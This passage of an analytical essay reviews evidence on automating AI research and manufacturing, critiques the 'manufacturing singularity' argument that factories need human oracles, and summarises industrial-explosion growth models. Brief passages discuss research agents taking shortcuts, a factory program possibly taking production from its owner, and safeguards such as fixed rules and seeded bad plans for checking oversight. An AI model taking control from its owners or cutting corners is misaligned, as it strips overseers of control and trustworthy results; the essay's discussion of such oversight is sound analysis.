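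In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

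A score of 82% doesn't mean that AI is 82% of the way to automating the job, because a person still has to find and correct whatever is wrong, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models meet the easier criteria first. The "no task" result understates what AI can do, because Epoch AI removes tasks from the test once AI can do them. It removed a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first attempts, and now partly automates that work.

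AI models may have trouble learning from failure more generally. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models repeatedly played a complicated game called Earthborne Rangers but showed little sign of improving. Kirgis and colleagues add that this was true over 30 attempts, even when the models could keep notes on what they had learned. Researchers usually spend months on a problem and learn from what goes wrong, so an AI that can't do this will need people to tell it when to change course.

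### What the Riemann proof says about AI research

On 20 November 2026, in the same month as Epoch AI's second test, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

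The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version appeared before the end of the month.

AI could do this and yet fail to write an acceptable conference paper because the Riemann hypothesis had a precise statement, which nobody had to choose or interpret, and a computer could check whether a proof was correct. The computer could check all 17 million lines even though no person could read them. A conference paper has to be readable by people, and both reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues complained that the agents' papers were almost impossible to follow.

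Some AI research is similar, in that a program can time new training code or measure a new algorithm's efficiency. A loop that raised only algorithmic efficiency, as in the models built on Jones's equation, could therefore consist largely of the kind of work AI does best.

Even there the resemblance is imperfect. Testing a training method can take weeks and a great deal of computing power, so the computing bottleneck might limit how many ideas AI could try. Results from small models may not hold for large ones, as happened with the agents' method for supervising stronger models. A higher score may also mean only that a model has become better at the test, whereas a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs.

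Anthropic thinks that work of this kind could take AI a long way. In its view, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. This fits the evidence from Genewein and colleagues that AI has become more efficient mainly through many small changes. In contrast, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology's commentary on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, accepts that AI could speed up narrow tasks such as improving efficiency but doubts that this would lead to broad recursive self-improvement or explosive progress.

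The disagreement partly depends on whether AI can learn to judge research. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good papers from bad ones, developers could use its judgments to train better researchers, much as they use the results of games or proofs. Every draft in the study was bad, but one of the outside AI reviewing tools the agents consulted recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own reviewer correctly rejected every draft, but nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one. Testing it on a mixture of good and bad papers would be an easy way to find out.

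### The work that people still do

At Anthropic, people still choose which problems matter, decide which results to trust and judge when an approach has reached a dead end. They also review code, and this review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of the code. An automated Claude reviewer also checks every proposed change. Anthropic calculates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

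Anthropic has tried to measure Claude's judgement directly. It picked 129 moments from records of research sessions at which a researcher had chosen the wrong next step. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

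These moments were chosen because the researcher had done badly. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, and Claude's suggestion beat that choice only about 20% of the time. Given both results, Claude would beat researchers at least half the time only if more than about two-thirds of their decisions were poor. Claude's judgement is improving quickly, but this evidence suggests it is more useful for giving a second opinion than for running the project.

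How much this matters depends on how much of the work is judgement. Anthropic estimates that setting direction makes up less than 10% of the work. If the share is 5% and AI makes everything else instantaneous, each researcher could do at most 20 times as much work. That would be an enormous acceleration, but researchers could not go any faster until AI took over some of the remaining 5%.

A single percentage doesn't show how much automation varies between tasks. Epoch AI has divided the research workflow of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings every few months would make it easier to see whether the last tasks to be automated are ones that delay all the others.

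### What researchers expect

Researchers' answers to survey questions about an intelligence explosion depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely they found one argument "to be broadly correct". The argument was that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", the resulting feedback loop could, in less than five years, make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster".

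A little over half of those who answered gave the argument at least "about even" odds, but fewer than a third called it likely or quite likely. Someone could find the argument convincing and still think AI would take a century to do nearly all research, because the question didn't cover whether or when that would happen. Progress at ten times the old pace would also fall far short of singular growth. The researchers answered before AI agents could do much research, so their views may have changed.

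More recent forecasts come mainly from people who build or test AI systems. In October 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. When it released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model was the intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space. An intern works on problems that someone else has chosen, so even if he is right, OpenAI has not yet reached its harder 2028 goal.

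Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, which Anthropic considers unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still set the direction, and Anthropic thinks current evidence points to this one. In the third, AI builds its own successors without people. Anthropic regards this as plausible but gives no probability or date.

Kirgis and colleagues asked for much shorter-range predictions. Before sharing any results, they surveyed twelve collaborators about "what frontier AI agents are capable of as of June 2026". The median respondent gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper that would earn at least a weak acceptance. Ten of the twelve correctly expected an agent to "take shortcuts" that a skilled researcher would have avoided, such as running experiments too small to settle anything. Nine of the eleven who answered another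 question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents got past every technical obstacle except one bug in the software they were running on.

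## The manufacturing singularity and the argument that factories will always need people

In AI research, people still choose the problems and decide which results to trust. Putnik, Shah and colleagues (2020), a group of engineers and computer scientists in Portugal, argued that factories depend on people in a similar way and always will. In their position paper, *Machine Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems and Manufacturing Singularity*, they introduced the term "manufacturing singularity" for the point at which this dependence would end, and argued that machine learning cannot take factories all the way there. They accept that their reasoning is not a proof.

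### A singularity confined to factories

After the manufacturing singularity, a manufacturing program would no longer need people for anything, including its own improvement. It would design products and their variants, decide how many to make, schedule the work and organize distribution. It would study the market and interpret customers' requests, even vague ones in everyday language. It would also design new machine tools and manufacturing processes, and keep improving itself in a positive feedback loop.

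Putnik and colleagues call this a narrow or weak singularity, reasoning that a singularity, like narrow AI, could be limited to one domain. The comparison is strained, because a chess program needs only the rules of chess, whereas this program would have to understand language, predict what people will buy and do original engineering. A program with all these abilities would be close to AGI, and there is no obvious reason why it would be limited to manufacturing.

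The definition doesn't include speed, so the term has more to do with human control than with runaway growth. A factory that ran without people for a century and improved itself by 1% a year would meet the definition, though its growth would be slow. Output could also surge without meeting it if people still made all the important decisions.

In the second part of the paper, which has the same main title, Putnik, Shah and colleagues (2021) searched for earlier work on manufacturing and found very little about AGI and no mention of a singularity. The closest match was a 2019 paper that used the label "industrial AGI" (I-AGI), which was also the only one they found that discussed a superintelligent version, I-ASI. These labels have the same weakness as the narrow singularity, because intelligence that only works in industry is not general in the usual sense.

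Putnik and colleagues also ask whether such a program would stay within manufacturing or might take control of production from the company's owner and "start to produce on its own". They leave this to future research and use the manufacturing singularity only as a reference point for judging how far automation has gone. A program able to run a factory would not necessarily be in charge of it, because the owner could cut off the electricity, stop paying suppliers or refuse to install an update, unless the program controlled those things too. Whether the owner stays in charge therefore depends partly on what the owner lets the program control.

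*Can a Technological Singularity Be Reached?* proposes the number of human jobs that AI eliminates as a first measure of how close factories are to the manufacturing singularity. The forecasts it collects disagree on whether the total number of jobs will fall. The AI expert Kai-Fu Lee thought AI would be technically able to replace 40 to 50% of US jobs. A McKinsey study, by contrast, credited personal computers with creating nearly 16 million more jobs than they destroyed.

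Jobs are a poor measure of independence. Suppose one factory employs 1,000 people who assemble products exactly as an AI system tells them to, and another employs a single engineer who makes every decision while robots do the work. Judged by jobs, the second factory is much closer to the manufacturing singularity, even though a person still makes all its decisions. Counting how often people have to correct or overrule the program would be more informative.

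### How a program learns from examples

The argument that factories will always need people comes from computational learning theory, which Leslie Valiant founded in a 1984 paper. Valiant counted a program as learned if a machine acquired it without explicit programming.

Let f be the rule that the machine has to learn, such as which parts meet a standard, and let F be the set of candidate rules. The machine is given examples, each marked 1 if it fits f and 0 if it doesn't, and produces its own rule, g. Valiant required only that g have an error rate of at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, which is why the theory is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The examples have to come from the same source as the cases the machine will later handle.

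If F is finite and the machine can always find a rule that fits all its examples, a standard result is that it needs no more than about

m = (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples, where |F| is the number of possible rules. With a million possible rules, and with ε and δ both set at 5%, that is 337 examples. With 2^1000 possible rules it is still only about 14,000. The difficulty lies in finding a rule that fits them, because no computer could try 2^1000 candidates one at a time.

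A machine can learn some kinds of rule from correct examples alone, without asking questions. Putnik and colleagues mention one kind that Valiant studied, in which a rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, and each condition offers a limited number of alternatives. Suppose parts have ten yes-or-no properties and a condition can offer at most two alternatives, such as "drilled or cast". There are then only 200 possible conditions. The machine starts with all of them and crosses out any that a correct example breaks. The remaining conditions make up its rule.

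For harder kinds of rule, the machine may need to query an oracle to search efficiently. In learning theory, an oracle is a source that can answer whether a particular case fits the rule. Putnik and colleagues consider these queries "absolutely necessary" for the more complex kinds of rule and write that "ORACLE implies human intervention". They conclude that no program can learn anything complex without a person, and that people will therefore stay at the centre of manufacturing.

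*Can a Technological Singularity Be Reached?* mentions one opposing view. Vinge thought complexity was the strongest argument against a technological singularity, but he expected large software projects, massively parallel computers and ideas from biology to overcome it. The paper answers that algorithm theory did not yet support this expectation.

### A person at every level

Putnik and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their proposed intelligent machine. The programs that run the factory are at level 0. A separate learning program at level 1 produces each of them, a separate learning program at level 2 produces each level 1 program, and so on. Every learning program has a human oracle, so a factory with five working programs and three levels of learning would have 15 roles for people.

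Putnik and colleagues use these levels to grade cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical processes and adjust to what those processes do. An I0 system does not learn. An I1 system learns the program that controls the factory, and an I2 system also learns how to learn that program. An In system has n of these learning loops.

Most of the systems they reviewed had at most one learning loop. They knew of no program that could learn another learning program for manufacturing, so they left the I2 system as a challenge for later work. AI research agents that revise their own methods of improvement now do something similar in software.

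Any real system has a highest level, and the learning program at that level stays as its designers made it unless somebody changes it. People therefore have to build the first version, but they don't necessarily have to answer questions at every level while the system runs.

### Four experiments on a manufacturing cell

Putnik and colleagues used a small manufacturing cell to show how much a learning program relies on people. The cell has a buffer, z, where parts wait, and three machine tools, a, b and c. A part might go from the buffer to a and back, or to b, then c and back. Written as letters, these routes are zaz and zbcz.

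All the correct routes form a language in the mathematical sense, and a grammar is a set of rules that generates them. Learning to control the cell therefore means working out the grammar from a few examples. The researchers reported the first three experiments in earlier papers and added the fourth for this one.

| Experiment | Type of language | Examples | Oracle | Rules in the grammar | Questions to the oracle |
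|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular | Correct routes only | Human | 110 | 142 |
| 2 | Regular | Correct and incorrect routes | Human | 16 | 146 |
| 3 | Regular | Correct routes only | n.a. | 12 | n.a. |
| 4 | Context-free | Correct and incorrect routes | Human | 7 | 2,148 |

A machine with a small, fixed memory can check whether a string belongs to a regular language by reading it once. Context-free languages are more complex because they can contain nested structures, like brackets within brackets. The fourth experiment therefore used trees instead of strings as examples, which gave the program many more possibilities to ask about.

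The number of questions from the program in that experiment rose steeply as the routes got longer. There were none about zz, in which a part visits no machine, 19 about zaz, 275 about zbcz and 1,854 about zabcz. The program also rejected the two incorrect routes it received, zcbz and zaaz.

Putnik and colleagues add that the same software would produce different results with different teachers, or with the same teacher on different occasions. They take this as further evidence that the human role is decisive.

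### What the experiments show

At ten seconds per question, a person would need about six hours to answer 2,148 questions, which is a lot of work for such a small cell. But this figure only measures how much help one algorithm needed, so it can't show that the help had to come from a person.

The count is also a poor measure of how hard the cell is to run. All six examples in the fourth experiment fit one short rule, that a part may visit any of machines a, b and c, in that order and at most once each. Only eight routes satisfy this rule, and an engineer could list them in a minute. The program needed so many questions because of the algorithm and the type of language the researchers chose. They call the cell "elementary" and did not set out to find the best algorithm for it.

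The resulting grammar also appears incomplete. As printed, its seven rules generate zz, zaz and zabcz but not zbcz, one of the correct routes in the examples. A computer could find this gap by checking the grammar against the examples, without asking a person.

For the third experiment, the researchers give "n.a." for both the type of oracle and the number of questions. If this means "not applicable", the program learned its grammar without asking any questions, and that grammar had fewer rules than either of the two learned with a human oracle's help for the same type of language. But a short grammar is not necessarily correct. The mathematician E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can identify every regular language from correct examples alone, because the learner may never find out that its rule allows too much. The program needs some sign that a route is wrong, but a collision or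 a spoiled part could provide it.

### Why the oracle need not be a person

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an oracle implies a person. In the same passage, Putnik and colleagues write that an oracle can be "a human expert, database, deduction system", and only the first of these is a person. In learning theory, an oracle's answers are equally useful whether they come from an engineer or a computer.

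Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, used in the first two experiments, illustrates this. It makes two kinds of query to an oracle. The first checks whether a particular string belongs to the language, and the second checks whether the current grammar is right. If the grammar is wrong, the oracle has to supply a string that the grammar classifies incorrectly. Angluin pointed out that random tests can replace the second kind of query if an approximately correct grammar is good enough. Researchers in the Netherlands have since used a version of this method to work out how bank cards behave. Their software sent messages to a card and treated its responses as the oracle's answers.

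A factory could do the same with a simulation of the cell, or with the cell itself if mistakes were cheap enough. The answers would have to be very reliable. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, a program would have only a 12% chance of getting through 2,148 questions without a wrong answer. A human expert answering the same questions would probably make some mistakes too. If teachers give different answers to the same factual questions, as Putnik and colleagues suggest, that is a reason to replace them with something more consistent.

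*«Окончательное решение остается за человеком»* ("The final decision stays with a person"; Леви, 2026) describes how Siemens and Nvidia already use AI-generated images to train a system that inspects circuit boards at a working plant in Erlangen, Germany. Engineers would normally need finished boards, both good and faulty, to train it. Here an AI generates thousands of realistic images from the digital design of a board that nobody has built yet, and some of the images include defects. The system learns from these images and then checks real boards. Siemens says the method can cut engineering work by up to 85%.

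Since the computer adds the defects itself, it can label each image without an expert. The images may still leave out kinds of defect that nobody thought of, which would then have to be found on the first real boards.

### The person behind the program

Putnik and colleagues, who had already run experiments with an automated oracle, anticipated this objection. They write that automating the oracle, or learning from databases, only appears to remove people, because somebody programmed the oracle and somebody has to interpret the data. They say chess and Go programs also only seem to act without people. They point out that even in unsupervised learning, where the examples have no labels, people prepare the training data and check what the program has learned.

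This correctly describes where factory software comes from, but people who were needed at the beginning may not be needed later. Most engineers can do their jobs without the teachers who trained them. AlphaGo Zero is a closer example, because people wrote its learning program but it needed no human help to choose its moves.

The amount of human work also matters. Suppose an engineer spends 40 hours writing a program that can answer questions about routes through a factory. If the factory uses the program for one product, that product required 40 hours of human work. If it uses the program for 1,000 products, each required about two and a half minutes. A person wrote the program in both cases, but the factory depends on people far less in the second.

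To show that the dependence is permanent, Putnik and colleagues would need to find a question that keeps coming up in manufacturing and that only a person can answer. If the factory makes new kinds of product that the old oracle doesn't cover, the oracle has to be extended. But that work requires a person only if no program can do it, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

### Goals and the judging of results

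The best candidates for such questions concern what a factory is for. An oracle is useful only if it has information that the learner lacks. For a route through the cell, much of this information is physical. A simulation or a test piece is enough to show, for example, that a hole has to exist before a machine can cut a thread inside it. But whether a scratch on the underside of a table matters depends on what people will accept.

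No program could work out that answer from its own output alone, but it could learn a good deal from sales, returns and complaints without consulting anyone at the factory. People would still supply the information, but as customers instead of workers. If the manufacturing singularity means independence from the workforce, depending on customers does not prevent it.

Putnik and colleagues also argue that the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paper clips, would be pointless without people and practically unable to evolve, since evolution needs a purpose. But natural selection produced human intelligence without a purpose. A pointless goal can also be easy to measure. A program built to make as many paper clips as possible could keep any change to its factory that raised output and undo the rest. The factory would be worth having only if people chose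 its goal, but it could run and improve without them.

A better reason to keep people in charge of goals is that someone should be accountable. In *Agent Manufacturing*, Zhang (2026) divides the mental work of coordinating a factory into five types: interpreting what customers want, allocating work, diagnosing faults, negotiating between conflicting aims, and governance. Governance means setting objectives, deciding how far to trust the systems below, and checking the outcome. Zhang thinks it should stay mainly human for the sake of accountability, whatever AI becomes able to do. The EU's AI Act similarly provides for human oversight of high-risk systems, including some used as safety components in products.

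This argument is about what companies and governments should allow. It could keep people in factories for a very long time, even if every claim about oracles were false. But it doesn't support the view that a factory without people is impossible, and a country that cared less about accountability could allow one.

Wei takes the opposite view of people's role in day-to-day decisions, arguing in the 2026 preprint *AI Autonomous Governance Factory* that once a factory becomes too complex for people to follow, keeping them in every decision slows it down. Wei therefore proposes that AI run operations while people work "above the loop", setting the strategy and the ethical limits. Separate fixed rules would block dangerous actions. For example, if an oven for soldering circuit boards got too hot, a rule would forbid further heating, and the AI could not override it to meet a production target.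 Major decisions, such as a safety shutdown, would still go to a person for review.

Wei, who develops control software for automated equipment, reports no experiments, so the preprint shows only what such a factory might look like. Even as described, the factory would not be fully independent. It would make much of its own equipment but buy parts such as sensor chips and the most precise optical components.

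### Factory agents in 2025 and 2026

Putnik and colleagues conclude that they are sure factories will almost exclude people from what they call the "physical part" of manufacturing, but not from the "soft" part. They don't define these terms, but the soft part presumably includes design, planning and other decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes no such exception, and expects that AI could replace human guidance in factories while robots replace manual labor.

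Zhang argues that automation is now moving in nearly the reverse order. Earlier waves took over physical work and routine decisions, and the people they displaced could often move into planning and coordination. AI agents based on language models are the first technology suited to that coordinating work. Older factory software could also negotiate and plan, but only within a fixed set of messages and options. The new agents can interpret unfamiliar requests and suggest solutions their designers did not foresee.

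Zhang's example is a company that makes housings for medical devices. One agent turns a customer's order into a design and flags a wall that may be hard to mould. A second finds that the best press is busy and splits another job between two machines to make room. A third detects that parts are slowly drifting out of tolerance and reports a possible cause, which is that recent work on the cooling system has made the mould's temperature unstable. A human engineer approves the design, and supervisors approve any risky action. No factory worked like this when Zhang wrote in May 2026, although some of the pieces existed.

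Conventional robots have long done repetitive work very accurately, but in the tests Zhang cites, robots still struggled with physical work that varies from one item to the next. In a 2025 benchmark, a general-purpose robot model succeeded in about 60% of simple grasping tasks after extra training, and when a task required precise placement, it could miss by more than two centimetres. Robots have improved since then, but these results show that physical work is not always the easier part to automate.

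*Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of the soft side. It screened 2,341 publications and found 88 that described a working agent built on a language model or something similar. Three-quarters of the agents were prototypes or in early testing, and only eight showed evidence of being at or near real use. The survey covers nothing published after its search ended in September 2025.

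Most of the agents helped people instead of replacing them. Henkel and colleagues recorded 230 purposes in total, since one agent can have several:

| Purpose | Share among the new agents | Share in a review of older industrial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Assisting users | 30.9% | 0% |
| Process optimization | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Monitoring | 15.7% | 8.5% |
| Planning | 6.5% | 35.6% |
| Scheduling | 4.8% | 15.3% |
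| Dispatching work | 4.3% | 13.6% |

The new agents seldom did planning or scheduling, which are both central to the soft part, but this supports the forecast less than it may seem to. According to the older figures, researchers had been automating both tasks long before language models. The new shares are also low partly because the agents had so many other purposes. The 15 that did some planning made up 17% of the total, and Henkel and colleagues suspect that unreliability kept the number down. The limitations researchers reported most often were that the agents had not been shown to work outside narrow tests, that they made things up or behaved inconsistently, and that good data were scarce. None of these means that a human oracle is needed, and better models or better data could reduce all three.

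Companies have gone further in 2026. At Erlangen, an AI planner suggests several ways to fill each new order, and a digital copy of the plant shows how each option would affect the workload and other orders. According to Леви, a person makes the final decision, and a fully autonomous factory is still a goal. NVIDIA (2026) has published a design in which a "Factory Manager Agent" coordinates other agents to find out why a circuit board failed or how to handle a rush order. IndustryWeek's *Rockwell’s Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI* (2026) reports that the plant uses AI ranging from older machine learning to new agents.

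China's plans are larger. According to Zhang, the country aims to have 1,000 industrial agents by 2027. Testing has become a concern there too. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reports that a forum at a Beijing conference in early December discussed how to test such agents' reliability and get them to work together.

So AI is entering the part of manufacturing that Putnik and colleagues thought it could not take over completely. They could reply that people still make the final decisions, and the evidence so far supports them. *Before The Robot Arrives* (Saifoulline, 2026) likewise describes a useful factory agent as one that helps engineers find out what could go wrong with a new machine before they install it, but doesn't approve the machine itself. But people could still be making the final decisions because the agents are unreliable, the law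 requires it or owners prefer it. The oracle argument doesn't concern any of these reasons, and the first may well become weaker as the agents improve.

Factories could track this directly by recording how often people reject or change an agent's decisions. Wei suggests thresholds for handing over control in stages. The first requires that engineers approve over 85% of the AI's proposals without changes, with no accidents from faulty AI designs for three months in a row. A later one requires that they intervene in fewer than 5% of its decisions. A low intervention rate could also mean that busy engineers had stopped reading the proposals. To check, a factory could mix deliberately bad plans with real ones during review, before any reached the machines, and count how many the engineers caught.

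## Whether automated industry could speed up its own growth

Factory output could surge even if people kept making the final decisions, as long as machines did the physical work of building more machines. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) use that term for a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, which then do the same. They published the paper through Forethought as a rough research note and say they are not very confident in its conclusions.

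### Three stages

In the first stage, AI would manage human workers. A worker might wear a phone with a camera, for example, so that an AI could watch and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such help would make workers about twice as productive, that better management would make firms about three times as productive, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise output about tenfold. The estimate that the manual workforce would double looks too high for the world as a whole, where manual workers already far outnumber office workers. The gain would also come only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

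The loop starts in the second stage, when robots can do all the physical work. Factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The network of factories would reproduce as a whole, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoid, because today's equipment suits human bodies, but later ones could take whatever shape worked best.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would build things almost atom by atom. Small things can reproduce quickly. Some bacteria, for example, double in number within hours. But nobody has built general-purpose machines of this kind, so this stage is much more speculative than the other two.

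### Why the loop would be later and slower than the one in software

Davidson and Hadshar expect the software loop to start first because mental work is easier to automate than physical work. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks, leaves more records to train on, and happens entirely on computers.

They also expect the industrial loop to be slower. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two years and algorithmic efficiency every year or less, but they think robot technology takes one to four years to double. Robots also take longer to copy than AI, since a company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies straight away, while a company with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to build millions.

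The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. To estimate how fast robots could double their number by themselves, Davidson and Hadshar compare what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so it needed about two years to produce as much as its capital was worth. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The calculation leaves out the mines and power stations that factories rely on, which would also have to grow. Davidson and Hadshar's main text suggests a doubling time of about a year, but their appendix suggests a few years.

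Whether growth then accelerates depends on how quickly robots get cheaper. If they become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. Good data on robots don't exist, so Davidson and Hadshar looked at how many times production in other industries had to double before costs halved:

| Industry | Doublings before the cost halves |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
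| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Robots (an investment firm's estimate) | 1 |
| Computer chips | 0.2 |

They conclude that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. The evidence is indirect, because the figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy count doublings of research spending rather than production, and the chip figure only restates the r of about 5 implied by Bloom and colleagues' data. Cheaper robots also wouldn't be enough, because factories and power stations would have to get cheaper at the same rate. The world has already built a great many factories and power stations, so doubling a small stock of robots would add little to that experience.

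### A stock that copies itself in a year

Suppose a stock of robots and factories takes one year to build a copy of itself. If the technology stays fixed, the stock doubles every year, so it grows exponentially.

Now suppose that the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of the stock, a value near the middle of Davidson and Hadshar's range. Each doubling then takes 2^(−1/3), or about 79%, of the time the previous one took. All the doublings together take

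1 / (1 − 0.794) = 4.85 years,

so growth is singular, with a growth exponent of 1⅓. If the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, the singularity would come after 7.7 years. If it doubled after every one, it would come after two.

However, a real factory takes time to build, so the last column below uses the same improving technology but assumes that no doubling can take less than three months.

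| Size of the stock | Fixed technology | Improving technology | Improving, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 3 years | 2.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 128 times | 7 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| About 1,000 times | 10 years | 4.4 years | 4.6 years |
| About 1 million times | 20 years | 4.8 years | 7.1 years |
| About 1 billion times | 30 years | 4.8 years | 9.6 years |

The minimum makes almost no difference to the first thousandfold increase in the stock, but growth eventually settles at a factor of 16 a year and there is no singularity. Without the minimum, the stock grows from a million to a billion times its original size in about 16 days.

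Fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think robots might eventually double in days or weeks, which they treat as the fastest possible speed. These animals show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but unlike robots, they don't need chip factories to do it. Critics of the essay have also argued that this estimate is too slow, because a superintelligence could design something that reproduces faster than any animal.

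### What input-output tables imply

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers. He assumes that AGI can do all human work but that there is no superintelligence and no other new technology. He calculates that a fully automated US economy could then double its physical output roughly every year.

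The calculation uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was right to within a couple of percentage points. Binder combined the 2017 tables for about 400 industries with data on the equipment and buildings each one uses. He then applied von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

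An economy with only two industries, machines and electricity, shows how this works. Suppose that making $1 worth of machines a year takes $1 worth of existing machines and 20 cents' worth of electricity a year, and that supplying $1 worth of electricity a year takes $3 worth of machines. Making $1 worth of machines a year then takes $1.60 worth of machines in total, including 60 cents' worth to supply the electricity. If nothing wears out, the economy's growth rate is 1/1.6, or 0.625 a year, and it doubles in about 13 months. If supplying electricity took twice as many machines, doubling would take about 18 months. Binder does the same calculation with hundreds of industries and includes wear.

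The real economy grows far more slowly because its workforce is limited. More factories would be useless without people to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Robots would remove this limit, and they might be cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

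In Binder's series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) takes into account construction delays and costlier mining, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets producers change their methods to suit cheap robot labour.

| Assumptions | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 2017 methods, plants running as hard as in a national emergency | 1.2 years |
| The same, with plants running every hour of the week | 9 months |
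| 2017 methods at emergency levels, with part of the output consumed | 2.2 years |
| Existing or older methods chosen to suit cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months |

The older methods help because American industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive machinery. A 1947 steel mill used more workers but less capital per ton of steel, which would be an advantage if workers were nearly free.

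Binder's essay understates how much the cost of automation matters. He writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. But in Part 1, with plants running as they do now, the same rise lengthens the doubling time from about 1.2 years to just over two years. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but significantly slower than without the rise.

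A more general objection is that full automation would change prices enormously, so the 2017 tables can't be used to predict what the new economy would look like. *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation* (Nakano and Nishimura, 2025) shows that when productivity changes, the shares of money that industries spend on one another stay fixed only if the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. But the tables may still show what the new economy could do, since producers could always keep the old methods if the new ones were worse.

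Today's economy could not start growing at this speed immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the change while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, but electricity and other utilities would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. Even if people consumed 80% of the economy's output, utilities would first double in less than six years, assuming plants ran at emergency levels and construction had no delays.

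The growth rate would therefore rise for several years and then stay constant. Output would then grow exponentially, and Binder's calculation alone gives no reason to expect a singularity. Any further increase in the growth rate would have to come from better technology.

### Construction time

Delays matter more the faster an economy grows. Binder illustrates this with an economy in which each unit of capital makes *a* units of new capital a year, and new capital takes a time τ to come into use. Its growth rate g satisfies

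g = ae^(−gτ).

If *a* is 0.7 and there is no delay, the economy doubles in about a year. A six-month delay stretches this to 1.3 years. If the machines were ten times as productive, *a* would be 7, and the economy would double in just over a month without the delay and in 3.7 months with it. With the delay, the tenfold increase in productivity therefore makes growth only about four times as fast.

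As with Ord's rounds of improvement, growth can't be singular if the delay never gets shorter, however productive the machines become.

Most factories now take one to two years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could cut construction to three to six months. The average delay would be about half that, because builders install some of the materials only at the end. Building that fast seems possible for an ordinary factory, but much less plausible for a nuclear power station or an advanced chip plant.

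### Energy, raw materials and land

Building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's remaining oil, according to Binder. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that ran on solar and nuclear power instead would take closer to two years than one to double at today's costs. One reader pointed out that the four hours of battery storage in Binder's model would not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed.

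Solar panels also have to collect as much energy as it took to make them before they produce a net gain. If that takes a year, capacity needs about eight months to double, even if all the panels' energy goes into making new ones. This limit comes from current technology, not physics. Duckweed, a floating plant that also lives on sunlight, can double in a few days.

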